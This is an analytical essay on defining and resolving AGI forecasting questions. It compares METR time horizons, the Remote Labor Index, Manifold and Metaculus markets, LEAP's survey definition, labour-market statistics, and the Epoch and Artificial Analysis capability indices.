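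Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used.

Changing the tasks also changes the results for old models. With the January suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. On a question about when a horizon would first exceed three hours, GPT-5 would have failed in August 2025 and qualified retrospectively five months later.

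*How to game the METR plot* argues that a model's horizon can rise a lot if the model gets a few of the longest tasks right, by luck or by overfitting. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Still, whether Opus 4.6 met a ten-hour threshold would have depended on whether those five tasks counted.

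The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human task times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A question about the doubling time would therefore be safer to resolve than one about a particular number of hours, though less informative about when AGI will arrive.

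In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the pattern of the shorter ones.

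METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

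It's hard to tell whether this means AI has reached LEAP's eight-hour mark, years before the experts' median. If the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon reaches eight hours only if the slope is at least 0.86. It would be 7.3 hours with GPT-5's slope and four hours with a slope of 0.6. The milestone may also be harder to reach than an 80% horizon of eight hours, because the institute describes it as 80% success on tasks "requiring 8 hours or more", which, read literally, includes longer tasks.

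METR also doesn't measure every model. Its 2026 list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A question that accepts only METR's figures could miss the first model to qualify.

### Paid projects and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index avoids estimating task lengths by using work that freelancers have already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

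An AI attempts each project from beginning to end. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The record rose as follows:

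| Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index evidently measures something that FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 don't, because Astra had nearly perfect scores on both (with its own adapter on ARC-AGI-3) but failed to match the professional on almost four projects in five.

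Human judgement makes the measure more realistic but less exact. A score of 41.3% represents 99 successful projects. If different evaluators rejected four of them, the score would fall to 39.6%, which would change the answer to a question with a 40% threshold.

### A market that resolves on the index

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* has such a threshold. Traders bet on the highest automation rate reported by 31 December 2026, choosing among bands that are mostly ten points wide. A score of exactly 40% falls in the 40–50% band. In an early copy of the market, traders gave that band an 11% chance and all scores of 40% or more a total of about 33%. They thought 20–30% was the most likely result.

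The market resolves only on official releases from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, so Anthropic's announcement would not be enough by itself. If those organisations release a clear successor to the index "with comparable scope", the market switches to the newest version. That rule allows the question to be resolved even if the old index disappears, but a harder version released in late December could lower the winning score from about 41% to, say, 15%, although AI had not become any worse.

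The AI may use any tools or harness that give it no unfair advantage over the human workers. Evidence that training on the projects substantially raised a score can lead to an adjustment or disqualification. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision. He may also include a model released in 2026 but evaluated after the deadline.

The most unusual term limits the AI's spending on computing to what people would be paid for the same work. If the AI completes N% of the projects, the judge sets the budget by adding up the human cost of the cheapest N%, then adding the highest cost in that group once for each project the AI failed. Suppose ten projects would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the AI completes four. The cheapest four cost $1,000 in total, and six failures at $400 each add $2,400, so the AI may spend up to $3,400.

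This rule prevents a company from winning with a system nobody could afford to use. METR limits the computing available to a model in each run, but a time horizon doesn't measure whether the AI was cheaper than a person. A question writer who cares about that has to add a condition on cost, as LEAP does in its definition of AGI.

### Do these measures follow general intelligence?

The time horizon mainly measures software work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An AI that can complete a week-long programming task might manage only tasks of a few minutes in some other job.

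A time horizon may not be meaningful for work in general. It depends on the time a task takes humans predicting how hard the task is for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which human time predicted difficulty poorly, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The Remote Labor Index is much broader and doesn't depend on that relationship, so it is the better basis for a question about generality.

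However, both measures use unusually tidy tasks. Each has clear instructions and a definite product, and none requires an AI to know a company's history or negotiate with colleagues. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who have little background knowledge. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on the index would be useful evidence but would not mean that AI could do whole jobs.

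AI does worse on messier tasks. METR found that AI's success rate dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update included tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

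The difference is also large inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. At the 80% level, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put extrapolated METR horizons at 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

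The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. METR did not measure the longer horizons directly, and they are instead converted from a capability index. Staff may also give an AI tasks that are impossible or too vague to complete. If a fifth of the tasks are like that, even a perfect AI cannot succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. But real work includes vague requests, and a good employee would ask for clarification.

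Employees also get better at their jobs, but both measures use separate tasks, so they don't show whether an AI would do a client's tenth project better than the first. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure, complicated card-based game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and Epoch told them that only the final fifth of the games would count.

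The models' scores did not improve. They also tried few kinds of deck, though the choice of deck can double the score a player can reach. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped more. The models could make some use of good advice, but did not work out good strategies from experience.

This is good evidence about those three models in that set-up, but weaker evidence about AI in general. The expert score of 20 comes from one experienced player, and Epoch acknowledges that a different harness might help. The experiment came before GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than people did. Those games are far shorter, though, and learning the rules of a small game is easier than improving at a large one over dozens of attempts. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's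 blog, reports that Claude Fable completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but the model had probably read a lot about Pokémon.

If a forecasting question requires a one-year horizon, that criterion could be both impossible to measure and unnecessary. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, whereas a team would normally split a month-long project into parts. If AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks and other AI systems can divide and coordinate the work, it might complete projects of almost any size without a longer horizon. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because somebody has to understand how the parts fit together.

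In August 2026, Cotra judged that AI was still very far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, a task that would take a person far less than a year, because it requires reliability and judgement over many exchanges with caterers, photographers and guests. In mathematics, AI was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, according to the same review. Cotra warned that the milestones favoured AI because they had to be easy to specify, a problem shared by anyone who writes resolution criteria.

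## Criteria based on jobs, costs and the labour market

Employers already have to judge whether someone's work is good enough, even in jobs as hard to specify as planning a wedding. A question writer can therefore define AGI by its role in the economy instead of by tests. An ability criterion is met when an AI could do people's jobs, an adoption criterion when employers choose it over people, and a statistical criterion when employment or economic growth changes. These criteria can give dates decades apart. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

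| Criterion | Example | What a "yes" shows about general intelligence | Delay after the ability exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can outperform professionals in every office job | A lot, if the range of jobs is wide | None in principle, though someone has to establish it |
| Adoption | Employers hire AI in place of remote workers | A fair amount, if it happens in many kinds of job | Months to years |
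| National statistics | US employment falls by a tenth | Little, because a recession could have the same effect | Years to decades |

### Being able to do the work

The best-known ability criterion comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* used this definition as the default for judging the company's claims.

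It is unclear whether "most" work should be measured by the number of workers or by wages. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, puts business and analytical jobs at 20.4% of the US labour force in 2025, and care and service jobs at 46%. If the judge counted workers, an AI that outperformed every business analyst and accountant would still be far from "most" work. It would get closer if the judge counted wages, because office jobs tend to pay more. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform.

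A company can use that vagueness to declare AGI at a convenient time. After OpenAI's board changed in November 2023, one trader on Manifold expected the company to set a higher bar for AGI, because declaring it would have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

LEAP, the survey that also produced the time-horizon forecasts, used a more exact definition in spring 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

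- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform.
- Its inference cost (the cost of running it) is no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance. Without that date, AI would have to outperform professionals who were also improving by using AI. A footnote in the institute's post describes the standard more loosely, as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A question that used the footnote's wording would set a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

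LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

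Metaculus's median for the strong AGI question is April 2030. The forecasters are different people, but the difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) used an easier economic definition of AGI, a system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and concluded in July that an Anthropic product called Claude Tag had met it.

### How much the AI may cost

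Suppose an accountant costs an employer $60 an hour and needs ten hours to prepare a company's accounts. The labour costs $600, so under LEAP's limit the AI may use up to $3,000 of computing. An AI that costs $2,500 qualifies, although few employers would pay four times as much for only slightly better accounts. An AI that costs $3,500 doesn't qualify, even if it finishes in ten minutes and a client in a hurry would pay for it.

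A generous limit makes sense if the aim is to establish when AI gains the ability, since the price of running AI at a given level has tended to fall quickly. If the price halved every year, an AI that just met the limit, at five times the cost of a person, would cost the same as a person after log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 years. Karger and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, chose the stricter rule for their survey. They counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as people do today.

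Inference cost also leaves out the cost of supervision. If the accountant spends two hours checking the AI's work, the employer pays another $120 that doesn't count towards the limit. The wording also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each task, each occupation or the average. An AI might cost a hundredth as much as a human for drafting letters but twenty times as much for preparing a complicated lawsuit. A question writer should specify which costs count and what range of work the limit covers.

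### One resistant occupation

LEAP's definition requires an AI to meet the standard in every occupation it covers, though the AI may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data on 830 occupations, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Suppose 400 of them are mainly non-physical and AI meets the standard in all but psychotherapy, perhaps because patients do worse when they know they are talking to a machine. On a literal reading, AGI would not exist, even though AI outperformed almost every office worker.

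If an AI had a 99.5% chance of meeting the standard in each of the 400 occupations, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of meeting all 400 would be 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. Success in one job makes success in others more likely, so the true figure would be higher.

Survey answers suggest that people treat "all occupations" as a much harder condition than "all tasks". Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2047, according to Karger and colleagues. The survey's median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, since earlier summaries showed only those about tasks.

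A percentage of jobs is a better condition than "every occupation". *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion between three forecasters, used the date when 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023 could be automated. This threshold prevented a small number of hard-to-automate jobs, such as psychotherapy, from deciding the result. Even with a shared definition, the forecasts differed widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil 40. LEAP could make a similar change by requiring success in, say, 95% of non-physical occupations, weighted by the number of people in each.

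### Letting a panel decide

No one will test an AI against top professionals in hundreds of occupations, so the institute has a panel vote on whether AI has reached AGI. This has an advantage over the three-person committee in the weak AGI question. If panelists set the bar for AGI at different heights, a majority forms only when AI passes the median panelist's bar, so the result doesn't depend on how high the most sceptical panelist sets the bar or how low the most enthusiastic one does.

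The result still depends on who votes. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. If all of them count as panelists, the public would hold 78% of the votes. The panel may also no longer exist when a vote is needed, since LEAP is planned to run only until 2028 and the experts' median date is 2050.

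A panel can also make mistakes, and forecasters have to allow for them. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035. If it exists, the forecaster expects the panel to recognise it with 90% probability. If it doesn't, there is a 15% chance that the panel will declare it anyway. The probability of a "yes" vote is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%,

which is half as high again as the forecaster's actual estimate for AGI.

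LEAP's first survey had a related problem. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

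An answer of 23% could therefore represent very different beliefs. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so certain that it will not win a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that AI transforms the world and everyone on the panel chooses the rapid scenario.

The institute accepted the objection and changed its wording, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. Its researchers defended asking about the panel on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. That is a good reason to include such a question, but not to report the answers as beliefs about AI. The 2026 question on AGI avoids the original error by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a real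 probability, though only of how a vote will turn out.

### The drop-in remote worker

An adoption criterion gives the decision to employers, who have money at stake. The most popular version is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire much as it would a new remote employee. The phrase comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that AI would be able to automate essentially all remote jobs by 2027. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* lets Aschenbrenner resolve the question if he chooses to. One trader pointed out that he has some incentive to confirm his own prediction.

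Daniel Reeves tried to turn the idea into a usable standard for Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which he judges himself. Under his standard, anyone hiring a remote worker should prefer the AI after considering its work, cost and speed. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, but one that is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster, might. Reeves has not decided how large the advantage must be, only that choosing the AI must "commonly make sense".

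The standard ignores employers' legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for preferring a person, as well as any need for someone to be physically present, so it is partly a test of ability. If regulators banned banks from using AI advisers, the AI could still qualify, but hiring records alone would no longer be enough to settle the question. Whoever judges the question would have to decide what the banks would have done without the ban.

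Reeves also wants the AI to cover almost all of the "Pareto frontier". On this frontier are the workers whom no one else beats on both price and quality. Suppose an employer can choose between four people:

| Worker | Cost per hour | Quality of work (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Barely literate assistant | $10 | 20 |
| Competent employee | $40 | 60 |
| Experienced professional | $100 | 80 |
| Rare superstar | $1,000 | 98 |

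An AI that costs $30 an hour and scores 85 is better and cheaper than the two workers in the middle. An employer would then have reason to choose a person only if they wanted to save money with the assistant or were willing to pay a fortune for the superstar, which is how Reeves describes the standard. But the AI has beaten only two of the four workers, so it covers "almost all" of the frontier only if the judge gives more weight to the kinds of worker employers usually hire.

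Participants in the market have not settled which human workers the AI has to replace. AI may first become the better choice for the cheapest and least skilled remote work, and one user suggested waiting until it replaces the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. Another user posted criteria, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7, that required a 90% success rate in at least three common fields, such as customer support, with no more supervision than the average human needs. These criteria would be easier to check, but an AI could meet them and still be useless for most other jobs.

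The required level of skill is also undecided. Reeves liked a Google DeepMind paper that offers three thresholds, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", which correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, so LEAP's definition is at the expert level. An automatic summary on Manifold listed the paper's criteria as though Reeves had adopted them, but he had only recommended the paper, and the page carries a warning not to trust such summaries.

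Reeves first required a Turing test but has since dropped it. A trader on Manifold had objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI. The same trader also complained that the market was "based on drop-in remote workers, which we won't define", and did not bet in it.

A question writer could avoid these arguments by counting how many people use AI, but that count is much weaker evidence of what the AI can do. Metaculus reports that 15% of US workers used AI daily as of May 2026. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every morning counts the same as one who has handed over most of their job, so the figure could reach 100% without AI replacing any remote workers.

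### The Labor Automation Tournament

Metaculus launched its Labor Automation Tournament in 2026, with 93 questions on employment, wages, AI use, education and the wider economy. Five professional forecasters take part alongside the public and must explain their reasoning. The table shows some of the forecasts from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) as of 5 December.

| Question (United States) | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half for 2035 |
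|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, change since 2025 | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Software developers, change since 2025 | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Lawyers and law clerks, change since 2025 | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Registered nurses, change since 2025 | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 9.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% to 13.6% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 51.7% | 66.9% | 50.1% to 79.3% |
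| Labour productivity, change since 2025 | +15.4% | +27.5% | +17.5% to +40.2% |

Questions of this kind are easy to resolve because nobody has to interpret a company's claims or decide what counts as intelligence. For the occupations, Metaculus will look up the employment figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every year. If the bureau reclassifies a job, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. However, the bureau advises caution in using the figures to follow trends. It builds each estimate from about three years of survey responses, so a sudden fall in employment would show up gradually.

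Employers also take time to change. Patrick Molgaard, one of the professional forecasters named in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, gives the example of workers who processed photographic film. Digital cameras had made their work more or less obsolete, but their number took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half. At that rate, a question that required a 90% fall would take almost 17 years to resolve.

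The tournament's forecasts fit poorly with Metaculus's AGI forecasts. Metaculus forecasters give a 50% chance that a system will meet the strong AGI question's criteria by April 2030. In the *AGI Outcomes* series, the median employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI is 39.7%, about a third below its 2025 level. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that employment will be down by about a third in 2035. Yet the tournament's lower quartile is a fall of only 11%. The two sets of forecasts may come from different people. Or perhaps the forecasters expect a system to pass the strong question's tests without being able to replace a third of workers, in which case they expect a false resolution.

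### Whether AI caused the change

US employment could fall by 5% because of AI or for other reasons, and the published figure would not distinguish between them. On Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, forecasters list a drop in birth rates and slowing job growth, along with AI, as reasons to expect less employment. A recession alone could make a question about such a fall resolve "yes". The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020 because of Covid-19. A question that treated a fall of three percentage points as a sign of AGI would have resolved "yes" that spring.

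Metaculus acknowledges that it can't attribute the forecast changes solely to AI. As evidence that AI plays a large role, it cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that employment will grow by about 3% over the next decade. The tournament's forecast is 5.2 percentage points lower. Metaculus also asks what will happen to employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks, and the median answer for 2035 is growth of 0.7%. On these figures, further AI progress accounts for 2.9 points of the gap. The other 2.3 could come from the spread of existing AI or a more pessimistic view of an ageing population. The comparison is rough because 61 people answered the main question and 48 answered the conditional one.

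Economists have trouble separating the causes even after the fact. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was not linked to whether the young people's employers had adopted generative AI. Researchers with detailed records can't agree on the cause, so a forecasting platform shouldn't write a question that requires its administrators to identify it.

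The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI could take over a lot of work without reducing recorded employment. Some Metaculus forecasters expect "dark leisure", in which people stay at work but do something else with the hours AI saves. Others point out that many jobs still need a person for one essential part, or that cheaper services attract more customers. Governments might also restrict the use of AI.

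### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to assume different rates of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, for example, and shortens years of research to months or days. Many people would call that AGI. The economists gave it a 14% chance on average, and their median forecasts for the economy are surprisingly moderate:

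| United States | All scenarios | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The participation rate was about 62% in early 2026. In the slow scenario, where AI is a useful assistant, the economists still expect it to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because of ageing and other trends unrelated to AI. In the rapid scenario, they expect it to fall a further 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people, which the authors attribute to AI. They caution that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways, so this is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

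The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to measurably affect productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. But they were far from certain, and gave about a one in seven chance that labour force participation would fall below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. AI experts expected faster growth than economists did, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year for 2045–2049.

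Round-number thresholds would make poor criteria for AGI. The median economist would expect a question requiring growth of 4% a year over five years to remain unresolved in 2050, even if AI had surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier. The US economy has also exceeded that rate without AI, growing by an average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. A question requiring labour force participation to fall below 60% could resolve without AGI, since the economists expect participation to fall that far by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly.

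Karger and colleagues also examined why experts disagree about the economy in 2050. Views on what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement than views on how quickly AI will improve. Two forecasters who both expect AI to surpass people in 2030 could therefore give dates decades apart for when growth will reach 4%, and their answers would mostly reflect their views on economics.

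## Resolving a question by a capability index

Employment statistics may lag the arrival of AGI by decades, whereas a new model's benchmark scores usually appear within days. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, so a question that runs until 2040 and depends on one test will probably outlast it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and its organisers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate.

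Forecasting platforms have written questions on two capability indices. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a statistical estimate of each model's ability. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of nine tests that the company chose.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI borrowed its index's method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Scores from students who took both exams show which is harder, so examiners can also compare students who took only one. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index does the same for AI models, using 41 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks each was tested on.

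According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's curve for time horizons.

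Epoch estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from the benchmark scores, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives the technical details. Google DeepMind funded that paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, but Epoch owns the index.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale could start anywhere. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If x is a model's ability on the raw scale, and s and g are the raw abilities of Sonnet and GPT-5, then

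ECI = 130 + 20 × (x − s) / (g − s)

A model at 170 would therefore be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The numbers are unrelated to the range of ability among people, although they look like IQ scores.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two follow from the formula.

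| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 95% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 much better than WeirdML does. Between 160 and 170, ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, but WeirdML still shows a difference of 12 points.

To estimate ability from a score, one can rearrange the formula:

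C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose a new model scores 60% on WeirdML and 80% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score implies an ability of 145.4 + 0.405/0.08 = 150.5, and the ARC-AGI score implies 145.4 + 1.386/0.21 = 152.0. If Epoch had only these two results and trusted its curves, it would put the model's ability between those two values. In practice, Epoch uses every score it has and reports a 90% interval.

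The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Together, these figures imply that the time horizon doubles every 130 days, almost exactly the rate METR measured. So the index probably tracks much the same progress as time horizons, in different units.

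### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories.

| Category | Test | What the AI has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out routine work across simulated office apps | 5% |
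| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks from a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) without inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
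| | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult academic questions | 10% |

If a model improves by 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and its other scores stay the same, its index rises by two points. AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, which comes from comparing models in pairs, much as chess ratings come from games between two players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50% and contributes 7.5 points to the index.

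Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average with a maximum of 100, while Epoch's scale has no maximum. As models approach 100, Artificial Analysis has to replace the tests, and the new average is no longer comparable to the old one. Epoch can add a hard benchmark without lowering every model's score, because its fit accounts for the benchmark's difficulty.

### Why the indices disagree about GPT-6 Astra

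A September 2026 magazine report listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 on Epoch's index, clearly ahead of every other model, but at only 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis's launch analysis, which the trade news site OODA Loop carried, also describes Astra as performing similarly to Sol on that index.

Much of the difference comes from which benchmarks each index includes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath and ARC-AGI benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis's includes neither, so Astra's most striking gains could not raise its score there. Astra also did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that was then part of Artificial Analysis's index.

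On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, which added tests of office work and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions. Astra was now four points ahead of Sol, though still behind Fable 5.1. In a page dated 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1 at 53. Within days, Astra had gone from no better than its predecessor to joint first on the index, although OpenAI had not changed the model.

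Two components account for about four of those six points. Astra led Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10% and so added 1.9 points. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model invents an answer it doesn't know, was 51% compared with Sol's 92%. This component had a weight of 5% and added another 2.1 points. Someone who cared less about hallucination could reasonably halve that weight, and whether Astra then fell behind Fable 5.1 would depend on Fable 5.1's hallucination rate.

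The indexes also disagree about models other than Astra. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 and GPT-5.6 Luna 51. Epoch's table puts Luna ahead, at 156.2 to Grok's 153.9, though their intervals overlap. Artificial Analysis also gave Luna the same score as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, while Epoch puts Luna about four points above it, which is more than three months of progress at the recent rate. A question about which company has the best model could therefore resolve differently depending on the index.

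### What version changes do to a forecasting question

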